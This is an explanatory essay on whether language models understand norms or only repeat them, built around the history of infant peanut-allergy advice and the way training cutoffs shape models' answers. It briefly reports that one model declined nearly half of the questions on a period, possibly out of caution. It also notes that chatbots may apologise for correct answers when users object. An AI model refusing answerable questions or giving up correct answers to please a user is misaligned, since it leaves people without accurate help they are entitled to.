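# Whether language models know norms or repeat them, and how training cutoffs affect the answer

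## Norms that change and models trained on old text

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. People ask chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about norms as well as facts, such as whether a phrase gives offence, how to treat a fever, or which function to call in a piece of code. The chatbots often answer that a practice is outdated. Even a correct answer of this kind doesn't show what the model has learned. It may have learned why the practice fell out of favour and be able to apply that reason elsewhere, or it may only have learned that recent writing tends to call the practice outdated. The age of the text also matters, because developers stop collecting it at some date and standards keep changing afterwards.

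Advice on feeding peanuts to infants is a convenient example because official bodies reversed it within twenty years and recorded nearly every step in a dated document.

### Advice on peanuts from 1998 to 2026

In its 1998 report *Peanut Allergy*, Britain's Committee on Toxicity advised parents to keep peanuts from infants until at least the age of three if a parent or sibling had an allergic disease such as eczema, asthma or hay fever. The committee, which advises the government on chemicals in food, called this a precaution. Peanut allergy seemed to be growing more common, a reaction could kill, and some researchers had suggested that removing peanuts from the diets of at-risk infants might halt the rise. The committee found inconclusive data on whether a mother's own diet mattered, but thought it unwise to rule out an effect.

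In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics similarly advised that high-risk infants have no eggs before age two and no peanuts before age three. Lin (2026), in *The Long Arc of Recommendations to Prevent Peanut and Egg Allergies*, describes this advice as an expert consensus and quotes an editorial by the physicians Aaron Carroll and Ron Keren on what went wrong. Carroll and Keren thought the committees lacked strong evidence but had a plausible theory and worried families who wanted an answer.

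The advice to wait then lapsed before any advice to start early replaced it. Greer, Sicherer and Burks (2008), in *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*, found little evidence that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months prevented allergic disease, and their report replaced the Academy's earlier policy. The British government followed in August 2009, after its review of the science found no clear evidence that eating or avoiding peanuts in early childhood made any difference, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Testing of government advice on peanut consumption during early life*.

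The case for introducing peanut early came from a comparison of Britain and Israel. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli babies usually start on peanut snacks at about seven months, while British babies at that time rarely ate peanut in their first year. The researchers who had noticed this set up the Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reported its results. The researchers recruited 640 infants aged between four and eleven months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat peanut or avoid it until the age of five. Those assigned to eat it were to have at least six grams of peanut protein a week, spread over three or more meals. At five,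 nearly all the children ate a measured dose of peanut under supervision, which is the strictest test for the allergy.

Among the 530 children analysed whose skin had not reacted to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut were allergic to it at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among the 98 whose skin had reacted slightly, the rates were 35.3% for avoiders and 10.6% for eaters. Across both groups, 17.2% of avoiders and 3.2% of eaters were allergic. Allergy and paediatric societies cited this result the same year in their *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*.

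Du Toit and colleagues also offered an explanation. A baby may become sensitive to peanut through skin contact with traces in the surroundings, whereas eating peanut may lead the immune system to tolerate it. If that is right, avoidance fails because the child is still exposed to peanut dust but doesn't eat the peanut that would have been protective. The researchers found some peanut even in the bed dust of children whose families were avoiding it. The trial used no placebo, excluded 76 infants whose skin had reacted strongly, and enrolled no low-risk babies, so it could not settle by itself what parents of other children should do.

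New guidance on feeding peanut to infants still came quickly. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) based its advice on each infant's risk. It said that infants with severe eczema or egg allergy should start peanut as early as four to six months, and that doctors should strongly consider testing them first. Infants with milder eczema should start at around six months, and the rest whenever suited the family, along with other solid foods. *Real-World LEAP Implementation* (Koplin, Soriano and Peters, 2022) reports that North American allergy societies dropped the call for routine testing in 2021. In Britain, the Committee on Toxicity recommended in 1998 that peanut be left out for three years. In a joint statement of 2018, it warned that deliberately leaving peanut out beyond six to twelve months may raise the risk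 of allergy.

The U.S. government's current *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, published in January 2026, tell parents of high-risk infants to talk to a health professional about peanut as early as four to six months, and to give other allergenic foods at about six months. Two months later, the allergist David Stukus called the infant section "outdated" in HealthDay's *Pediatric Allergy Specialist* (2026). Stukus wants all infants to start allergenic foods at around four to six months, without testing, and says that the 2017 testing advice, which he co-authored, was also wrong.

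The meaning of "high-risk infant" also changed. In 1998 it meant a baby with allergic relatives. In the LEAP trial and the 2017 guidelines it meant a baby with severe eczema or egg allergy, and Stukus would now remove egg allergy from the definition. Two documents can therefore give opposite advice about "high-risk infants" while referring to different groups of babies.

The case for feeding peanut early still rests mainly on the trial, because the new advice's effect on allergy rates across whole populations is less certain. The American Academy of Pediatrics reported in 2025 that, in a database of US medical records, peanut allergy among children up to three had fallen by 27.2% after the guidance changed. Hugh Sampson, another co-author of the 2017 guidelines, supports early feeding but doubts that study. In Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies*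 (2025), he pointed to larger and more rigorous studies in Australia and Sweden that found no significant fall, and thought better diagnosis might explain part of the US decline.

### The same verdict with different knowledge behind it

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to keep peanut butter from a baby until age three, and the model replies that the advice to wait is outdated. The parent can't tell from this reply whether the model has learned why the advice changed, has learned only that it changed, or is repeating the wording of recent parenting pages.

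People can also hold a correct rule in these different ways, and it affects what they do next. Samady, Jibrell and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Understanding and Implementation of Early Peanut Introduction*, interviewed 49 parents of infants in the Chicago area. Most did not object to introducing peanut early, but many believed its purpose was to find out whether the child already had an allergy. Such a parent would give the approved answer if asked whether to delay, but would have little reason to keep feeding the child peanut after the first time. One parent who had understood the paediatrician this way gave peanut butter once and stopped, whereas the children in the LEAP trial ate peanut every week for more than four years.

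The misunderstanding showed only when the interviewers asked how often the parents gave peanut and for how long. Testing what a model knows also requires asking about more than the verdict. But many web pages recount the LEAP trial, so a model could repeat the explanation as easily as the advice.

### What people do, approve of and prescribe

A norm is a shared standard for what people should do in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The term covers table manners, moral rules and professional standards. It also doesn't distinguish between what people do, what they approve of and what an authority prescribes, and these can change at different times.

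*Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms, which is built around people's expectations of what others will do and what others will disapprove of. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to do so, and that expectation can be enough because nobody gains by switching. Other rules ask people to forgo something they want, such as jumping a queue, and people may follow these only if they also expect others to disapprove when they don't. An official guideline can exist without either expectation, at least when it is first published. A committee can rewrite it quickly, whatever parents currently do or think of one another.

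Peanut advice shows how far the three can diverge. Koplin and colleagues report that most parents in a large Australian study still withheld peanut for the whole first year after the recommendation to delay it ended in 2008. Behaviour changed only after the LEAP trial and new national guidelines. In Melbourne, the share of infants who had eaten peanut by their first birthday rose from 28% in 2007–2011 to 88% in 2018–2019, though peanut allergy in the city fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%. American parents changed less. In a 2021 national survey, four years after the US guidelines, fewer than one in five had introduced peanut before seven months, and fewer than three in five by twelve months.

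Approval is harder to measure, but willingness gives a rough idea of it. The review *Peanut Allergy in Children* cites a survey of new and expectant caregivers of at-risk infants in which 31% were willing to give peanut before or at around six months, while 40% preferred to wait until after eleven months. Experience with older children can also make caregivers favor waiting. One mother told Samady and colleagues she was shocked that the rules had changed since her twelve-year-old was a baby.

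In 2010, for example, delay was outdated as official advice in Britain and the United States, but most Melbourne families were still waiting. A model that calls a practice outdated without distinguishing official advice from common practice may be right about the advice but wrong about what people do.

A practice can become outdated because usage drifts, an authority changes its rule, or the reasons behind the practice fail. The reasons for delaying peanuts failed in two stages. Reviewers first noticed how little evidence supported delay, and years later the LEAP trial produced evidence against it. American paediatricians had already withdrawn their advice seven years before the trial. Many norms change without such a trial. A word for a group of people may fall out of polite use without any experiment or founding document, because people gradually stop accepting it. Peanut advice is an easier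 case than most because a reader can check both the date of the change and the reason for it.

### How developers make a language model

Developers first gather text such as web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. They split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. A large model has many billions of parameters and trains on trillions of tokens. Researchers call the trained model a base model.

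Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it favor current advice over old. The training text may include both a 2001 leaflet that tells mothers to wait before giving their children peanuts and a 2017 guideline that tells them to start. To predict both well, the model has to pick up clues about the kind of document it is processing, such as a date, a turn of phrase or a mention of the trial. A base model therefore need not have one position on peanuts. The most likely continuation is advice to wait if the prompt is the opening of the old leaflet, and advice to start if it is the opening of a recent article on allergy prevention.

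A base model also makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the answers in example conversations written by people or other models. In preference tuning, people or a judging model compare different answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both stages can change the values a model's answers express as well as their style. A model may therefore call delaying peanuts outdated because recent articles do, or because the people who rated its answers during tuning preferred ones that followed current medical advice.

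A model's training cutoff is the date when its developers stopped collecting training text. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2005 could have learned the official advice to wait, but none of the later reversals. One with a cutoff at the end of 2012 could have learned that the advice had been withdrawn and that researchers did not yet know what should replace it. Text collected through 2018 would include the LEAP trial and the American advice to consider testing high-risk infants first, and text collected through 2022 would also include the guidance that made testing optional. A model with a cutoff in February 2026 could have learned the new federal guidelines but not the criticism that Stukus published in March.

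A training cutoff is the date of the latest text a model learned from. A model trained in 2026 may well learn from pages written in 2000 that are still online, along with newer text. It may not know much about the last months before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model's effective cutoff for a subject, meaning the date its knowledge of that subject reflects, is often earlier than the cutoff its developer states.

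Many chatbots can now also search the web, so they can report guidance published last week. The search adds a new page to the model's input but doesn't change its parameters. A correct, up-to-date answer may therefore show that the model found the right page and give little evidence of what it learned in training.

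## What separates knowing a norm from repeating it

When a chatbot correctly tells a parent that the advice to delay giving babies peanut is outdated, its answer may come from repetition, dated knowledge or a grasp of reasons. A model is repeating when it produces the verdict that most often accompanies similar wording in its training text. It has dated knowledge when it has stored the fact that one norm replaced another at a certain time, even if it has not stored why. It grasps the reasons when it can explain why the norm changed and apply those reasons to cases it has not seen. The same model may grasp the reasons for one norm and only repeat the verdict on another.

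The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats grasping a reason as a set of abilities. A person who understands why a moral claim is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can work out the claim from the reason, and the reason from the claim, and can do both for a similar but not identical case. Hills is writing about moral claims, but the list fits medical advice just as well. Someone who learns that eating peanut early may lead the immune system to tolerate it should be able to conclude that families ought not to withhold it, and then reason about another food in the same way.

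Applying a norm to a new case is the most informative of these tests for a language model, because a model could imitate the other abilities by drawing on published accounts of the peanut trial. People fail at new cases too. Hills cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and recognises blatant cases. He can sometimes see why a subtler remark is sexist when somebody explains it, but he is bad at applying the word to the next subtle case.

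### What each account predicts about peanuts

All three accounts predict the same answer to the parent's original question, so a tester has to change the question to distinguish between them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) offers a useful rule for doing this. It defines a coherent policy as one that gives the same verdict as long as the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and can respond when those features change. None of the nine models tested met this standard throughout, and rewording a scenario alone could shift how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. In the peanut example, a tester can vary the wording, the year, the evidence or the food.

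| What changes | Repetition | Dated knowledge | Grasp of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording, for instance "groundnut paste" for "peanut butter" | The verdict may change with the vocabulary | Same verdict, if the model recognises the practice | Same verdict, unless the new words describe a different baby or risk |
| The year, for instance what a doctor would have advised in 2012 | The most familiar verdict, whatever the year | The right advice for each year | An account of what doctors did not yet know, perhaps with the wrong dates |
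| The evidence, for instance a trial that found no difference | Still "start early" | No stored answer | No case for starting early, and none for waiting either |
| The food, for instance one with no published advice | The verdict that goes with the most similar wording | No stored answer | Reasoning from how the allergy develops, with a warning that nobody has tested this food |

The wording test should ask, in old-fashioned words, what a parent ought to do today. If a base model instead continues an old leaflet with advice to wait, it has only predicted the leaflet correctly. The test also needs care because some changes in wording change the substance, as when guidelines redefined "high-risk infant".

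2012 is a better year to use than 2003 or 2020 because it falls after the old advice was withdrawn and before the new advice arrived. A model that has learned only the old and new advice will probably give one or the other. But a model that gets the date wrong may still know the reasons, just as a doctor may understand why early feeding works and misremember when the guidelines changed.

To vary the evidence, suppose that the LEAP trial had found the same allergy rate among children who ate peanut and children who avoided it. Early feeding would have lost its main support, but delay would not have gained any. Sensible advice would then have looked much like the American position of 2008, when paediatricians found little evidence that waiting helped. A model that goes straight back to "wait until three" has only exchanged one familiar verdict for the other.

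The lesson about peanut does not extend to every food. Doctors tell parents not to give honey before twelve months because it can carry spores that cause botulism, a danger unrelated to allergy. But many parenting pages give this rule too, so a correct answer about honey could still be repetition. A tester could avoid this problem by inventing a food, such as a flour made from a newly farmed seed that has begun to cause allergic reactions and leaves traces in household dust, and asking whether babies should eat it. A good answer would include both the resemblance to peanut and the caveat that one trial on peanut can't establish what happens with another food.

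### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Nature published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. The roadmap distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that "you can perform well but not understand." He explained that performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

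The terms "competence" and "performance" come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what a speaker knows of a language from how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people often infer competence from performance when they judge one another, but that this inference is much less reliable for a language model. Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem: an evaluator can't easily tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

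One reason is the amount of text the models are trained on. May points out that it includes the moral test questions experts devised for people, along with published commentary on the answers. A model that does well on such a question may have been trained on it. The roadmap therefore calls for new questions designed so that guessing won't work, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

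According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. A chatbot might correctly explain that babies can become sensitive to peanut through the skin, even though that explanation played no part in its verdict. The verdict might have come from the wording of the question, and the explanation from text that usually appears alongside that verdict.

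The roadmap recommends changing the details of a case and checking that the model's verdict changes only when it should. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine when it protects a surprise party. Advice about feeding a baby peanut should take severe eczema into account. The day of the week should make no difference in either case. Evaluators should also vary the format, because researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or called for a brief open reply.

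Haas and colleagues also raise the problem of pluralism, which May does not expect a clever test to solve. Norms vary between cultures and professions, so a model that gives the same verdict everywhere may be consistent and still wrong in many places. The roadmap suggests that evaluations written for particular cultures may eventually be necessary.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes another test, challenging the individual steps of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation should fail there. Suppose a model says that avoiding peanut backfires because household dust exposes the baby anyway. The tester might ask whether avoidance would work in a home with no peanut dust. A model that only repeats the explanation has fewer ready-made replies to copy. The test is weaker for famous controversies, where critics have already published the obvious challenges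 and others have answered them.

Many existing tests don't measure whether a model knows a norm. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complain that most give the model a scenario with the moral features already highlighted and then grade its verdict. *Position* (2026), a paper on the state of such tests, criticizes them for often using questions about values in place of questions about norms. In the peanut case, for example, the committee that advised delay in 1998 and the allergists who now advise early feeding all wanted to protect children, so a questionnaire about values could find no difference between them.

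May does not think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His stated complaint about the research is more modest. He objects that people speak of models' "moral expertise" when no test for it exists yet.

### The sceptical argument

Training cutoffs seem to give the sceptic a short way to settle the question without any of these tests. The argument runs as follows.

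1. The model calls a practice outdated because its training text does.
2. With an earlier cutoff, the model would have endorsed the practice.
3. A verdict that depends in this way on the date of the data is not understanding.

If all this is right, a model that calls a practice outdated does not thereby show that it understands the norm.

The claim about training text sounds almost too obvious to dispute, since a model's knowledge does come largely from text. But the text disagrees with itself, and it includes reports of the trial that changed the advice. A model may call delay outdated because many sentences say so, or because it has connected the trial's results with the advice. Only the former is repetition, and the sceptic needs evidence that it is what happened. (Tuning may also have produced the verdict.)

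A model trained on prediction can learn more than stored phrases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's behaviour changed. Unlike medical advice, though, Othello has a few exact rules, and the experiment doesn't show that any particular model has learned the reasons for a particular norm.

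The claim about an earlier cutoff depends on which cutoff the sceptic means. A model trained on text up to 2005 would probably have endorsed delay, but one trained on text up to 2012 might well not have. The 2005 model would have lacked both the evidence against delay and the statements that it was outdated. To find out which of these matters, a researcher would need training text that contains the evidence but not those statements. For peanut, the cutoff would have to fall in 2015, between the report of the LEAP trial and the allergy societies' statement on it later that year.

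Even a model that endorsed delaying peanut might have understood something. On Hills's account, nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so nobody in 2000 could have understood why babies should avoid peanut. That seems harsh on a committee that presented its advice as a precaution. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, allows for partial understanding in such cases. He imagines Anna, a journalist deciding whether to tell her family that she is leaving for a dangerous region. She sees that the truth would worry them, which is a reason to hide it, and that hiding it would mean lying, which is a reason not to. After careful thought, she lies. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong choice but still credits Anna with partial understanding, because she saw how each consideration bore on what she should do.

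A tester could apply Dishaw's idea to models with old cutoffs. One might answer only that children must not have peanut before age three. Another might answer that this advice is a precaution based on thin evidence, and that a trial comparing babies who eat peanut with babies who avoid it could overturn it. Both endorse a practice that turned out to be harmful, but the second knows much more about the basis for the advice.

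A verdict that depends on the date of a model's training data may still reflect understanding. An allergist who understood the subject perfectly would have changed their advice on peanut when trial results came out in 2015, because there was no trial to cite before then. When a norm rests on evidence, someone who understands the reasons for it should answer differently before and after that evidence arrives. A model's verdict would count against its understanding if it depended on how many pages repeated it, regardless of the support those pages offered.

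The origin of a belief doesn't settle what its holder can now do with it. Most people take their first norms from parents, teachers and the period they grow up in. A medical student may memorise a guideline for an exam and learn when it doesn't fit only later, after treating patients. Nobody would test that doctor's understanding by asking what they would have believed if they had trained twenty years earlier.

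The sceptic is right that if a model has read a verdict thousands of times, repeating it correctly is weak evidence that the model has learned anything else. That is a good reason to ask the model harder questions, but not evidence of how it will answer them.

Some sceptics argue that text alone never gives access to meaning, so a model trained on this morning's newspapers would understand no more than one whose training data ended in 2005. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* retells Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus that listens in on the messages between two stranded people. It learns to predict the messages well enough to pass for one of them, but fails when it has to connect the words to circumstances it can't observe. Philosophers who think that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words disagree. The dispute matters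 less for peanut advice than for some other norms, because parents, like models, have never watched an immune system learn to tolerate peanut, and nearly everything that anyone knows about it is in writing.

### What people learn from being told

Philosophers have long asked what a person gains by accepting a moral claim on someone else's word. Hills calls a moral claim offered without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. She thinks it can pass on knowledge but usually not understanding, because understanding consists of abilities, which, like swimming, people acquire by practice and can't easily learn from an explanation.

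Someone who repeats a norm may not understand the reason for it. In a case by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, a man called Sam can't decide whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining an expensive suit, so he phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam does the right thing, but if he never grasped why it was right, he has, in the terms used for models, little more than a correct verdict on one case. He may again not know what to do when a short adult is drowning, or when the suit is old and cheap.

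A language model is in some ways like a person who has heard a great deal of testimony and done nothing but listen. If Hills is right, one might expect such a person to end up with dated knowledge at best. But the model has two advantages over this person. Its training text contains reasons, objections and worked cases as well as bare verdicts, and training is a kind of practice, because the model has to repeatedly predict what comes next in explanations and arguments. Experiments are needed to find out whether this practice builds the abilities on Hills's list.

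In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd uses Sam's case to argue that testimony can be a source of understanding. He distinguishes deference, where the hearer relies entirely on the speaker's work, from cooperative testimony, where the hearer also draws substantially on their own background knowledge. A parent who already knows how allergies develop may understand the new peanut advice as soon as a doctor mentions the trial. For a model, the corresponding question is whether what it learned about peanut is connected to what it learned about immune tolerance, which the invented flour would help to show.

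In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa rejects Hills's division and argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks a list of skills in giving and following explanations is too narrow to define it. On her view, a person who reliably judges well may understand a great deal but explain it badly. A test that grades explanations could underrate a model in the same way. But Sliwa also objects that Hills can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. A model has read many descriptions of humiliation but has never been laughed at in person, and this lack of experience may matter more for norms about insults than for norms about weaning.

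People often need only a verdict. Hills notes that nobody objects to trusting others on non-moral matters, and most parents sensibly take feeding advice from a doctor without studying immunology. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that even on moral questions, relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. A chatbot with accurate dated knowledge of infant feeding would serve most parents well, but it would fail them when their baby's case differed from those in the guidelines or when the guidelines had changed since its cutoff.

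### Whether knowing a norm requires a stake in it

In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, a March 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun raise a different objection. They argue that people are bound by norms as well as conforming to them. Someone who breaks a norm risks gossip, shame and a damaged reputation, and children spend years learning to feel the right emotions at the right moments. Chatbots only predict how a conversation will go. They have no reputation to protect, and they may apologise for a correct answer if the user calls it wrong. Some of the essay's examples, such as sudden racist tirades, come from the chatbots of early 2023, but the argument that chatbots have nothing at stake doesn't depend on them.

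Being bound by a norm is different from knowing it. A historian can explain the etiquette of duelling and judge an unfamiliar quarrel by its rules, even though nobody will think less of the historian for declining a challenge. Having something to lose probably helps people learn norms, though, because embarrassment draws attention to exceptions that no rulebook lists. A model would have to learn these exceptions from what people have written about their embarrassments.

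Dishaw gives a reason not to fully separate knowing a norm from acting on it. He describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a badly needed medicine and raise its price. The manager can say exactly why this would be wrong, but doesn't see that as a reason not to do it. Dishaw thinks the manager's understanding is defective as well as his motives, because he doesn't conclude that he shouldn't do it. Someone who reaches that conclusion and then gives in to greed has a different fault. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes a related distinction between knowing which reasons support an action and being disposed to act on them, and notes that either can occur without the other.

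This suggests looking at what a model does as well as what it says. A chatbot might correctly tell a parent that delaying peanut is outdated and explain why, but then, when the same parent asks for a month-by-month feeding plan, leave peanut out until the third birthday. It would have failed to apply its own advice. Detecting this failure doesn't require deciding whether the chatbot can feel shame.

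### People as pattern completers

The objections so far assume that people do more than predict what comes next. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes that prediction is mostly what people do. It models each person as having something like a language model in their head, already trained on the language and culture of their society. In this model, a person decides what to do by predicting what someone like them would do in a similar situation.

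In the paper's running example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She is hungry and likes apples, so she will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it, she will probably take the banana. Remembering a rule that forbids eating apples would change her behaviour more, and on many more occasions. If the banana were replaced with a plate, she would need no rule against eating the plate, because her trained network already makes that very unlikely.

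Leibo and colleagues separate explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour but are hard to describe exactly, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. In their theory, explicit norms work through what a person is currently attending to, while repeated experience builds implicit norms into the network. The theory offers an explanation of why people confidently enforce norms they can't justify. It also has a close parallel in chatbots, which may have older advice stored in their parameters while reading a new guideline in a search result.

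If the theory is right, much human norm-following is close to repetition, and the sceptic can't fault models merely for completing patterns. But the theory starts by assuming that people resemble language models. The main argument given for it is that it explains familiar facts about norms more simply than theories in which people maximise some reward.

The theory also preserves the difference between repeating a norm and grasping the reasons for it. Leibo and colleagues treat weighing options and consequences as a practice that people learn from their culture and use where it seems appropriate. Someone who has learned it can apply it to a food that no guideline mentions. Peter, who opposes sexism but can't recognise new cases of it, still lacks something that other people have, even if he and they are all completing patterns.

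### Three senses of "outdated"

"Outdated" can mean no longer common, officially replaced, or no longer supported by reasons, so asking whether a model knows that a practice is outdated also requires deciding which meaning to use. A practice can be outdated in one sense and not in another, as delaying the introduction of peanut to infants was in Melbourne in 2010.

Leibo and colleagues give other examples in which official change came first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laws on social distancing sometimes changed before people's informal expectations did. Researchers who compared American states that legalised same-sex marriage at different times found evidence that legalisation itself changed attitudes. Usage can also change without any authority ordering it or any new reason for it. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues, once a minority that kept to a different convention grew to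 about a quarter of the group, everyone else adopted the minority's convention, though nobody had discovered anything wrong with the old one.

The stated reason for a norm can also be a poor guide to whether people should drop it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some traditional rules about food and hygiene began as arbitrary religious directives and may have lasted because they happened to protect communities from disease, long before anyone knew why. A person who dropped such a rule because its stated justification was false might have fallen ill. For many conventions, such as wearing black at funerals, the main reason to comply is that others do. Understanding that reason means seeing that it would no longer hold if people stopped following the convention.

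The newest norm need not be the best one. The advice to delay giving children peanut was new in 1998. A family that ignored it and fed peanut to a baby with eczema was behind the official guidance but was doing what the LEAP trial later supported.

New norms can be evil as well as mistaken. Doering and Norman, in *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, recall how quickly German professional ethics changed between the Weimar Republic and the Nazi regime. "Health" came to mean the health of a nation and a supposed race, and those who took part used this meaning to justify forcibly sterilising and killing people with disabilities. A language model trained on German professional writing up to 1939 might have reported, accurately, that the profession had replaced its older ethics. If it had only repetition or dated knowledge, it could not have told that the change was for the worse. A model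 that grasped the reasons behind norms might have noticed that the new ones rested on pseudoscience, if enough of the older arguments survived in its training text.

A much milder case, from 2026, concerns infant feeding. The allergist David Stukus called the infant section of that January's federal dietary guidelines outdated. His current advice is closer to the 2021 guidance in which North American allergy societies stopped calling for routine testing. A model that ranked advice by date would put the federal guidelines first. To judge whether Stukus is right, it would have to weigh what testing babies first achieves against the downsides of making them wait.

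## When a model's training data ends, and what year the model assumes it is

To rank advice by date, a model needs to identify when each piece was current and what the date is now. It can get both wrong. A developer may state a training cutoff of June 2024 for a model whose information on many subjects mostly reflects 2020. The same model may give the right year when asked but use verb tenses that fit a different year.

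### Why knowledge lags behind the stated cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring an effective cutoff separately for each source in a model's training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well several models predicted each version. A model predicts text best when it has trained on the same or nearly the same text, so the month whose versions it predicts best indicates which version of Wikipedia it trained on.

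The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the public training data for the reason and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text dated from before 2023. Most of this older text came from Common Crawl, a widely used public archive of web pages. Each new release of the archive contains many pages written years earlier, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. The software that developers use to delete duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The makers of another model, FalconRW, left out Wikipedia's own site, but their model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

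Duplicates can also keep a model up to date. Pythia's developers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and the model's effective cutoff matched that month closely. Another version they trained without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff.

The sources in a model's training data also end at different dates. The first LLaMA model was trained on a Wikipedia copy from August 2022 but on web pages collected no later than 2020, so no single cutoff date describes both.

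Events shortbefore a model's cutoff pose a further problem because people have had little time to write about them. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts that researchers had extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a stated cutoff of June 1, 2024. The dates in the collection peak at 2020, about four years before that cutoff, perhaps partly because people were still writing about later years. A guideline published shortly before a cutoff may likewise be scarce in the training text.

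Users can't easily find a model's effective cutoff by asking it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. Answers from xAI's Grok-4 got worse for events from late 2024 onward, which fits the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff of July 2024 but gave its own as September 2021, and it did much worse on events after September 2023.

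Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on questions about the period from February 2023 onward, and worse again from December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training text may have ended at the first date and that a smaller update followed. However, the model declined to answer 47% of the questions about the period between the two dates, so part of the first drop may reflect caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

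Anthropic now publishes two dates for each model, a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". It lists both as January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. A parent still can't tell from these dates whether the model knows the US dietary guidelines published that month.

A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that some developers may count only the main training text when they state a date. The human preferences they collect later for tuning can add a little newer information.

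In one test, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. Its answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds. It omitted the European Union's limit of 15 micrograms, set in February 2024, a few months after the model's effective cutoff, and included no warning that the rules might have changed.

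### An invented example with 10,000 documents

A model can lag behind a change in a norm even when its training text includes the new norm, because the old one may still appear more often. Suppose a model learns about feeding peanut to infants from 10,000 documents. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the years when officials recommended neither delay nor an early start. 8,000 of the documents predate the change and advise delay. Of the 2,000 later ones, 1,500 advise an early start and 500 repeat the old advice. If the developers had stopped collecting text soon after the change, there might have been only 200 later documents, 150 with the new advice and 50 with the old.

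| | Cutoff long after the change | Cutoff soon after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier documents, all advising delay | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Later documents advising an early start | 1,500 | 150 |
| Later documents advising delay | 500 | 50 |
| New advice as a share of all the text | 15% | 1.8% |
| New advice as a share of the later text | 75% | 75% |

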